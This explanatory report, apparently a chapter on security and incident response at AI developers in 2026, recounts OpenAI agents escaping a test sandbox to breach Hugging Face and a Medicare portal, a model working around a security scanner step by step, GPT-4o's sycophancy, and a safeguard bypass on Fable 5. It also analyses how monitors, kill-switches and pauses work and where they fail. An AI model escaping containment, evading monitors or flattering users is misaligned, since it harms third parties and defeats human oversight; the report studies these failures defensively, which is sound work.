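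There is better evidence that Anthropic spends money and time on security. In May 2025, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just above the minimum of 5% that it expected to need. In 2026 it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer. These figures measure effort, and a developer can put a lot of effort into security and still overlook a way to steal the weights.

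Outside auditors have certified Anthropic under ISO 27001, and auditors who reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls suggested important improvements. The company also hires specialists to simulate attacks. But according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls for the weights and redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The secrecy is understandable because attackers could use the details, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether, for example, two-party authorisation has exceptions. Anthropic could have an independent team attempt a simulated theft and publish only how long the security staff took to notice it, which would reveal little to attackers.

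### Extending general security standards to AI

Anthropic bases much of ASL-3 on general security standards, including ISO 27001 and NIST's control catalogue. OpenAI also aligns its security programme with ISO 27001. The rules in these standards on access, logging and software changes need little adaptation. The standards are less helpful on model weights, training data and agents because they were written for ordinary software, and NIST has started to fill these gaps.

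NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds AI-specific tasks to a general guide for software developers. It advises developers to store weights separately from training data and to consider extra protection such as multi-party authorisation, digital signatures and isolated networks. It also adds a practice of checking training data for tampering before use. A normal code review would miss a poisoned dataset because the code that reads the data can be correct.

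In August 2025 NIST proposed five "control overlays" for AI systems, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An overlay is a selection of controls from the NIST catalogue that experts have adapted to a particular use, so that each company does not have to work through hundreds of controls alone. The overlays for agents could be especially useful, because many existing controls assume that a person operates each account.

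NIST followed this in December 2025 with a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile and accepted comments on it until 30 January 2026. The profile applies the goals of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Unlike the overlays, it mainly helps companies set priorities and lets them choose the specific controls. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private developers, so neither project would by itself oblige Anthropic to protect its weights against the attackers it currently excludes.

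Developers also need to know whether someone has altered a model. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a specific set of weights. As part of this work, Anthropic added digital signatures to all internal model traffic. The signatures have detected one fault so far, which was harmless.

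## Preventive, detective and corrective controls: OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Anthropic designed its security standard mainly to keep intruders away from its models. OpenAI had the reverse problem in July 2026, when it failed to contain its own agents. During a test of their hacking ability, the agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

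OpenAI had an isolated environment to prevent an escape, monitoring to detect misbehaviour, and a security team to correct the damage. Each control had a gap, and OpenAI has since published a good deal about how it tried to close the gaps.

### Nine days to find the source

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
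| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after an outage of a shared system |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system, but agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
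| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely cause |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research organisations publish reports |

The first detective control that worked was Hugging Face's. KQED reported that the company detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), recounts that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the FBI had also been alerted by the time OpenAI noticed.

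OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its reconstruction of the events, and METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood wrote 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May and June and the six days after the attack when OpenAI had not yet noticed it. Most of the evidence on how the organisation failed therefore comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are credible because they damage its reputation, but outsiders cannot tell what it left out.

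### The warning in May and the repair in July

OpenAI had at least two chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicate in ways OpenAI had not allowed and use the internet when they should have been offline. On 5 July, after agents overloaded a shared system, the security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and had the system rebuilt. The tests then resumed. The leaders responsible for this response did not realise that agents had been communicating on a large scale, or what that meant.

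OpenAI repaired the system that had broken down but did not address why agents were misusing it. In ISO's terms, it fixed the fault but did not take corrective action. The company's separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents may have contributed to this. The outage and the agents' disobedience were the same problem, but an outage looks like a matter for the security team and a disobedient agent looks like one for researchers.

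Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance, and adds that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards the industry should adopt. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that alignment (making an AI system behave as intended and respond to human oversight) failed as much as security did.

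These explanations are compatible. Poor alignment explains why the agents tried to get out, and poor escalation explains why OpenAI was still running the tests about six weeks after a team had seen agents do so. Escalation is much easier to fix. A developer can require staff to treat any agent on a network it should not reach as an incident, whoever notices it, and to stop similar tests until a named person has read all earlier reports on the same system. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The contents list of its technical report also includes a plan to centralise incident response.

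### Preventive controls: too much reliance on isolation

OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. This is reasonable for estimating inherent risk, but it meant the tests relied on isolation for protection that several controls provide together in a product. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws.

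After the incident, OpenAI measured how much the missing safeguards would have helped. With the software and system prompt that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If 1% of unprotected runs led to an attack, a hundredfold reduction would cut the expected number of attacks in 20,000 runs from 200 to two. Even two attacks could be serious, so a developer would still need good isolation.

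A developer has to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do without them. Monitoring can stay on, because monitoring without intervening doesn't lower the model's score. OpenAI had good reasons to remove the filters from these tests, but those reasons did not apply to the monitors.

The choice of tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident came from this group. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. A developer could limit the time and effort agents spend on such tasks rather than delete them, because the hardest tasks show when a new model has become more capable. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken or impossible task and stop.

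On 18 November, OpenAI summarised its new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The approach has four layers, which the table sorts by control type.

| OpenAI's layer | Purpose | Control type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Makes the model less likely to attempt unauthorised actions | Preventive | The model may behave differently in situations its training did not cover |
| Sandboxing (isolation) | Limits what the model can reach | Preventive | Unknown flaws and configuration errors |
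| Blocking safeguards | Stop a prohibited action | Preventive | They have to recognise the action as prohibited |
| Monitoring | Alerts staff to suspicious behaviour | Detective | It helps only if someone acts on the alert in time |

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises the same post. OpenAI concluded from the July attack that it could not rely on isolation alone to contain capable models. Its most capable models now train without live internet access and behind several barriers. Once employees start using a model internally, they can give it access to the web and the company's chat system and code, which weakens the isolation and makes OpenAI rely more on its other layers of protection.

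OpenAI has more layers of control than it had around the July tests, but the number of layers matters less than whether they fail independently, as the earlier calculation showed. OpenAI uses AI models to monitor other AI models, and the monitors may share the blind spots of the models they watch. The barriers around training have the advantage of not depending on any model's judgement.

### Detective controls: what OpenAI had chosen to watch

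OpenAI was monitoring many of its models before July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it focused on the workloads it considered riskiest, mainly the training of frontier models and their use by employees. These workloads combined strong models with tools and access to sensitive systems. OpenAI did not monitor the tests that led to the attack, although they gave hacking tasks to a strong model with reduced safeguards.

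OpenAI presumably considered the tests less risky because they were isolated. If so, its choice about monitoring relied on the isolation holding, and nobody was watching when it failed. Developers should instead choose what to monitor based on how much damage an agent could do if it got out, which would make hacking tests the highest priority.

Another part of OpenAI had already learned that approving actions one at a time was not enough. OpenAI said in a post on 20 July, the day it traced the attack to its own agents, that it had paused internal use of a new model designed for long tasks. The model had worked around a security scanner through a sequence of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring to judge whole sequences, but it had not extended this kind of monitoring to the July tests.

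OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. For the stronger Astra models, OpenAI requires monitoring for every use with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this by describing it as a fifth of a computing cluster. If the monitored models use 100 units, the monitors use another 20, or one sixth of the 120 total. Monitoring's share of the company's whole computing budget may be much smaller. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say how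 much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored 30%, monitoring would use about 6% of the budget.

The system saves computing power by examining most activity only briefly. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, simple detectors first look for suspicious patterns inside the model. Activity they flag goes to an AI reviewer, together with a random 5% of the activity they clear. Activity from frontier training and the company's internal coding agents goes directly to the reviewer. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads more of the record before the system alerts a person.

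The random sample is better at catching long campaigns than single acts. If the detectors wrongly clear one harmful action, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If they wrongly clear 20 harmful actions by the same agent, and the system samples each independently, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The AI reviewer must still recognise a sampled action as harmful.

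### Testing the monitors on the July attack

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left isolation, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

This result supports OpenAI's decision to widen its monitoring. The system recognised the behaviour in real records, and the alert came early enough for staff to prevent the attack. But OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at catching the types of behaviour that occurred in July. Catching the same incident is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

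The replay also could not test how the agents would have reacted to having actions blocked, because their recorded actions were fixed. In its July post, OpenAI warned that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system. Agents that found some of their actions blocked might hide later ones better.

The replay also did not show what staff would have done with the alert. In May, people at OpenAI saw similar behaviour and the tests continued. Staff are also more likely to ignore an alert if they have just dealt with dozens of false ones. If a developer monitors a million agent sessions a day and 0.01% of them cause a false alarm, staff receive 100 false alarms a day. At half an hour each, checking them takes 50 hours of work a day. OpenAI could make its result much more informative by publishing its false alarm rate and letting outsiders write test incidents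 that the people who tune the monitors have not seen.

An unplanned test followed on 20 September, when a research model reached the internet during training because of a configuration error. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running. This is better evidence than the replay because the event was new and a person responded to it.

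However, this is only one event. A monitor that catches one incident out of one could still have a true detection rate as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to catch 29 in a row to rule out a rate below 90%. Developers should not wait for 29 real escapes, but they can stage them, much as companies hire people to attack their networks. OpenAI also knows only about the incidents that a person or system detected.

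The preventive controls failed again in September. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that its new network controls would stop a single compromise from giving a model unauthorised internet access. It was still moving workloads to the new environments, so this run may not have had the full protection. Even so, OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening its isolation and had again left a way out, which is a good argument for backing up isolation with monitors.

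### Corrective controls: pauses and restart conditions

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from producing output in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then introduced a more limited way to run code and decided workload by workload what could resume. It also quarantined the weights of the research model that had driven the attack.

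In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

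The August measures were only partly a correction of what had gone wrong in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, which already committed the company to pausing at that level. It is therefore hard to tell whether the attack alone would have led OpenAI to stop training.

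OpenAI set specific conditions for restarting some of the work and vague ones for the rest. A workload could resume once it ran in an environment that met the new security requirements, which an auditor could check. For the largest training run, OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs and establish "more evidence of alignment", but it published no figure or test result that would be enough. Managers under pressure to catch up with competitors could easily conclude after a few weeks that they had enough evidence. A developer can reduce this risk by writing the conditions when it stops the work, before the delay becomes expensive, and by requiring approval from someone not responsible for the training schedule.

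During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. If companies adopted the proposal, a restart would depend on a written argument, which might be poor but which reviewers could check for gaps.

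### Stopping a workload within 35 seconds

A decision to pause a model has little effect if nobody knows where it is running. OpenAI's researchers run many separate experiments and often change the software for them, so a stop button inside each experiment would be unreliable. On 9 November, the company introduced a central tool that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, is connected to every research workload in which a model produces output.

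*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room stops a job. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room issues a unique number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the system that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a person cancels the authorisation, and the model produces nothing more for it. This takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay.

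Staff take far longer to decide than the tool takes to act. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The process could therefore take about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the replay left more than 30 hours, but an agent that already held stolen credentials might need only minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

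The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful change for other developers to copy, because it takes few resources and sets in advance what happens in case of doubt. Without it, staff might keep a run going while they look for proof that something is wrong. The rule also reduces the danger Carlucci and colleagues described, that a company makes the right decision only after the damage is done.

If Control Room breaks down, the system refuses all requests until it works again, which engineers call "failing closed". This prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling the tool. According to The Insider, this already applied to research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. One faulty service can therefore stop a large part of the company's research. OpenAI can accept that more easily for experiments than for ChatGPT, where the same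 fault would cut off paying customers. It has separate systems for taking down models that serve the public.

Every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case. This makes Control Room a preventive control as well, since a job without approval should not start. How much it prevents depends on who approves the safety cases and how closely they read them. OpenAI had called proper safety cases an aspiration only six weeks earlier, so many of the approved documents are probably much simpler.

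Control Room can stop a model from producing more output, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. Passwords an agent has copied remain exposed, and a program it has installed on another company's computer can keep running. The other company has to deal with these problems itself, so it needs to know about them.

### Notifying the owner of a system

In August, OpenAI discovered that its agents had also gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It notified the Australian government on 10 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website as one of several similar admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

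The access went undiscovered for one to three months, and the notice came 10 to 40 days after the discovery. The first delay is a problem of detection, and wider monitoring should shorten it in future incidents. To shorten the second, OpenAI needed a rule about whom to tell and when. Better monitoring would not have helped, because OpenAI already knew about the access.

Even if OpenAI discovered the access on the last day of August, it took twice as long to give notice as the five days the EU Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. The EU deadline may not apply to an Australian portal, but it shows what a regulator considers feasible. OpenAI was much faster with Hugging Face, disclosing its involvement the day after it made the connection, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and made it public. When an intrusion isn't yet public, a developer is under less outside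 pressure to tell the victim and is more tempted to finish its own investigation first.

A developer may have good reasons to check before it alarms a government, since an agent's records can be long and confusing. But the victim needs time to change passwords, look for altered data and save its own records before they disappear. An operator that keeps access logs for 60 days would have deleted everything from June by 10 September.

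The GDPR's practice of notifying first and adding details later would also suit intrusions by AI agents. A developer could commit to a 72-hour deadline for telling the owner of any system its agents have entered. The notice would give the time of access, the accounts involved and a contact person. Data protection staff already know how to run such a process, but they would have to extend it to intrusions in which no personal data leaked and to victims who have no contract with the company.

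### California's allegations

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

Bonta had been one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that provided for an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The July attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a committee that concentrated on future products could have missed it. Alabama's attorney general opened his own investigation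 in August, after a group of states had written to OpenAI demanding transparency.

OpenAI had already conceded some of the facts, writing in August that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed. However, its public statements contradict the charge about its culture. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites the pause in training its most capable models as a choice it made for safety, and by which it lost ground to competitors. OpenAI says it made that choice without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

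The pauses are evidence of how OpenAI behaved after July, but they do not explain why it let the tests continue after the warning in May. Bonta's figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what he counts. An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and an agent that breaks into a hospital could each count as one incident. A company that monitors more of its work will find more incidents, so a court or regulator that judged developers by the number of incidents would give them a reason to monitor less. It would be fairer to judge a company by how severe each incident was and how long the company took to notice and report it.

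### Tests that other companies set up

OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company ran itself, whereas Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed problems with tests that outside companies had misconfigured. eWeek reports that models from Anthropic and Meta accessed real organisations during evaluations. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April.

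Outside testers bring special skills and more independence, but a developer that lets a supplier run the test environment also hands over its main preventive control. If the supplier accidentally connects a practice network to the internet, a model that follows its instructions to attack everything it can reach may attack a real company. Better alignment would help less here than in OpenAI's case, because the model may be unable to detect that the target is real.

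Supplier control is an established part of data protection and IT security. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a controller may use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees, and the contract must allow for audits. Under NIST's catalogue, organisations should set security requirements for outside services and monitor whether the suppliers meet them. A developer can apply these rules almost unchanged to testing companies. The contract should state who watches the agents during a test, who can stop the test and who informs a victim.

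An annual audit would be too infrequent for an environment that changes with every test, so the developer also needs a technical check before each run. For example, the developer can run a harmless program inside the test environment that tries to contact an outside server the developer owns. If a message arrives, the environment is not isolated and the test does not start. Someone other than the person who configured the environment should run the check and repeat it after every change.

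Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations after the incidents and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. Halting the evaluations directly addressed the failure, since any further test could have had the same fault. It would be sensible to restart them only after every supplier has shown again that its tests are isolated, including suppliers whose tests had caused no trouble.

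Anthropic separately delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company made this decision independently of any safety incidents. The delay may have given Anthropic time to improve its safeguards, but by the company's account it was not a response to the misconfigured tests, so it should not count as a corrective control.

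## Business continuity: an outage, a rollback and a withdrawn model

The pauses in testing and training in 2026 mainly delayed the developers' own work. Stopping a model already in use also interrupts customers' work, as a server failure does. For such interruptions, business continuity practice helps a company decide what to restore first, how fast, and how much recent work it can accept losing.

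### From impact analysis to recovery objectives

A business impact analysis ranks activities by the harm that losing them would cause. NIST's contingency planning guide for US federal systems divides the analysis into three steps. An organization first works out which activities depend on each system and how long it can tolerate an interruption. It then lists the staff, equipment, software and data needed for recovery, and finally decides the order in which to restore its systems. ISO also publishes guidelines for this analysis but does not prescribe a uniform process.

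The company then sets two targets for each activity. The recovery time objective is the longest time a service may be down before the company must restore it. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent data or work, measured in time, that the company may lose. A developer's targets might look like this:

| Activity (invented targets) | Harm if it stops | Recovery time objective | Recovery point objective |
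|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | Nobody notices an attack that someone prepares with the model | 15 minutes | No lost records |
| Model access for business customers | Hospitals and banks lose services that depend on it | 1 hour | 5 minutes of account records |
| Consumer chat | Users lose the model and their earlier conversations | 4 hours | 1 hour of conversations |
| Training run | The next model is late | 12 hours | 3 hours of training |

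The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter than the interruption customers can tolerate, because they need time to catch up afterwards. If a hospital can tolerate two hours of disruption to automatic transcription, including the half hour it needs to process the waiting recordings, the developer has at most 90 minutes to restore the service.

Monitoring comes first in the table because the model is less safe without it. If the developer cannot restore monitoring within 15 minutes, it should consider taking the model offline. An ordinary impact analysis could easily miss this, because it treats a stopped service as the harm to avoid.

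Faster recovery costs more, so NIST advises companies to weigh that expense against the cost of an interruption. The resulting plan names the people responsible and lists each step. NIST's sample policy requires a test every year. Without one, a company may discover during an emergency that it cannot read its backup.

### How often to save a training run

A training run periodically saves the weights and whatever else engineers need to resume it. After a failure, they restart from the last save and repeat the work done since.

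Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, or $30,000 an hour, and saves its state every three hours. If a failure is equally likely at any moment, it destroys 1.5 hours of work on average, which costs $45,000. A failure just before the next save destroys three hours of work and costs $90,000. The saving interval therefore sets the recovery point, which is the most work a failure can destroy. If the developer's managers want to lose no more than one hour of training, it has to save at least hourly.

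Saving more often also costs money if each save interrupts training. Suppose a save takes two minutes and uses $1,000 of chip time, and the run fails once a day. If the developer saves every *T* hours, the daily cost is about $24,000/*T* for saving plus $15,000 × *T* for repeated work.

| Saving interval | Average loss per failure | Daily cost of saving | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $45,000 | $8,000 | $53,000 |
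| 1 hour 15 minutes | $18,750 | $19,200 | $37,950 |
| 1 hour | $15,000 | $24,000 | $39,000 |
| 30 minutes | $7,500 | $48,000 | $55,500 |

The cheapest interval between saves is √1.6 hours, or about 76 minutes. This calculation excludes the cost of chips sitting idle during a repair. If engineers need an hour to replace a broken part, the idle chips add $30,000, however often the run saves its state.

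The latest save is also not always usable. If corrupted data entered the run two days ago, every save since then contains its effects, and the developer has to go back 48 hours, which costs $1.44 million. It can do this only if it has kept older saves.

### The outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI's services failed for more than four hours on 11 December 2024 because of a change intended to make them more reliable. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the company was installing a new service to collect data about its computer clusters. It manages these clusters with Kubernetes, a program that distributes work across many machines. A control plane administers each cluster. The machines that answer users can mostly run without the control plane, but they need it to look up each other's addresses.

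The new service made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines did this at once and overwhelmed the control plane. OpenAI had found no problem when it tried the service on a test cluster the day before, because the fault appeared only above a certain cluster size. Its engineers had checked how much memory and processor capacity the service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

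Stored copies of the addresses kept the machines working for up to 20 minutes, which hid the fault while the installation continued. Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had found the cause by 3:16, when customers began to notice errors. But the installation reached the last clusters at 3:20, and the first cluster did not recover until 4:36. Engineers needed the control plane to remove the new service, but it was too overloaded to process their commands. They regained access by shrinking clusters, blocking some requests and adding capacity. All services were back at 7:38.

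OpenAI therefore detected the problem within minutes but took hours to correct it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), a reliability blog post, emphasises unexpected interactions between parts of the system more than the failure of any single part. Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, written for the hosting company Render, argues that a few lines of configuration could have made the outage much less severe, if OpenAI's systems resemble Render's.

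OpenAI announced five remedies:

- installing changes in stages, while monitoring both the services and the clusters
- deliberately introducing bad changes, to test whether its systems detect and reverse them
- giving engineers emergency access to the control plane in any circumstances
- making the machines that serve users less dependent on the control plane
- starting clusters faster, and regularly practising the replacement of an entire cluster

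Each stage of a rollout has to last long enough for faults to appear. If stored addresses can hide a fault for 20 minutes, OpenAI needs to wait longer than that after changing one large cluster before it changes the next.

Emergency access is probably the most useful remedy for other developers, as long as it does not depend on the system that engineers need to repair. OpenAI reported a problem similar to the lockout in another outage, when an unresponsive control plane complicated its recovery. The language model played no part, as with the Redis fault of 2023, so developers can apply ordinary continuity practice to this kind of failure unchanged.

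### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It also supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The service was still running, so a continuity team that monitored only downtime would not have detected the problem.

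The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

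Both the training and the trial relied partly on users' immediate approval, which flattery tends to increase. A larger trial would only have measured the same approval more precisely. The expert testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI had no rule for blocking a release over their doubts.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. This combination of a quick partial fix and a slower full one is a good example for other developers, provided that they also review the emergency prompt. The rollback worked because OpenAI still had the earlier version ready to run, but it could not undo any decisions users had already made with the model's encouragement,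 such as quitting a job.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the evidence is only indirect or based on testers' judgement. The company also added sycophancy tests and promised to announce even subtle updates. Willison (2025) compared the company's explanation of the fault, which was in the model's personality, to a good outage report.

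Under the new rules, OpenAI's managers still decide how much weight to give testers' doubts. OpenAI could instead automatically delay a release when an expert tester objects in writing, until someone outside the product team has answered the objection.

Developers also need a recovery target for bad behaviour. For example, a developer could run the same 1,000 test conversations on the live model every day. If the model normally endorses a harmful plan in 20 of them, chance alone would usually keep the number between about 11 and 29. Restoring the previous version whenever the number reaches 40 would cause very few false alarms and would not depend on user complaints. The test would catch only problems its conversations cover, so the developer would still need to read complaints.

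### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the US government required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the model, including its own foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

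The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension kept little from attackers. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The order gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so outsiders have only Anthropic's technical assessment.

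Customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Amazon's cloud service recommended Opus 4.8, among others, in a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). But for 42 minutes on the night of 16 June, requests to Opus 4.8 failed more often than usual, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Anthropic did not link these errors to the suspension.

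Buying the same model through several cloud companies did not help, because the order applied to the model's developer, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026). A second American developer might not be a safe alternative either. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". A customer that cannot accept this risk may need a model whose weights it can run itself, even if that model is weaker.

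Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality. If Anthropic had known this, it could have kept American users online. But it might have had to collect identity documents from huge numbers of people, which would create the same privacy problem as OpenAI's age checks.

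The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and government researchers had tested it. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Sobhan, Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for its current and future models.

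The restored model's classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than before and passes the blocked ones to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a group called BridgeMind measured a fall in the model's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified this result, but customers who used Fable 5 mainly for debugging may have regained access to a worse service than the one they had paid for.

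Customers can prepare by testing a substitute on their own tasks. Suppose Fable 5 completes 180 of a company's 200 test tasks and Opus 4.8 completes 150. Opus 4.8 completes about 83% as many, but if the 30 lost tasks are all security repairs, the company has no substitute for that work. The older model may also have faults that its developer fixed in the newer one, so developers should keep testing any version they plan to fall back on.

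### Who should decide on a restart

NIST recommends that only one named person, with a named successor, have the authority to activate a recovery plan. Before normal operations resume, staff have to check that the data are complete and the system works. After an outage like OpenAI's, the engineers in charge can reasonably decide for themselves when to resume, because customers need the service back and the checks are mostly technical.

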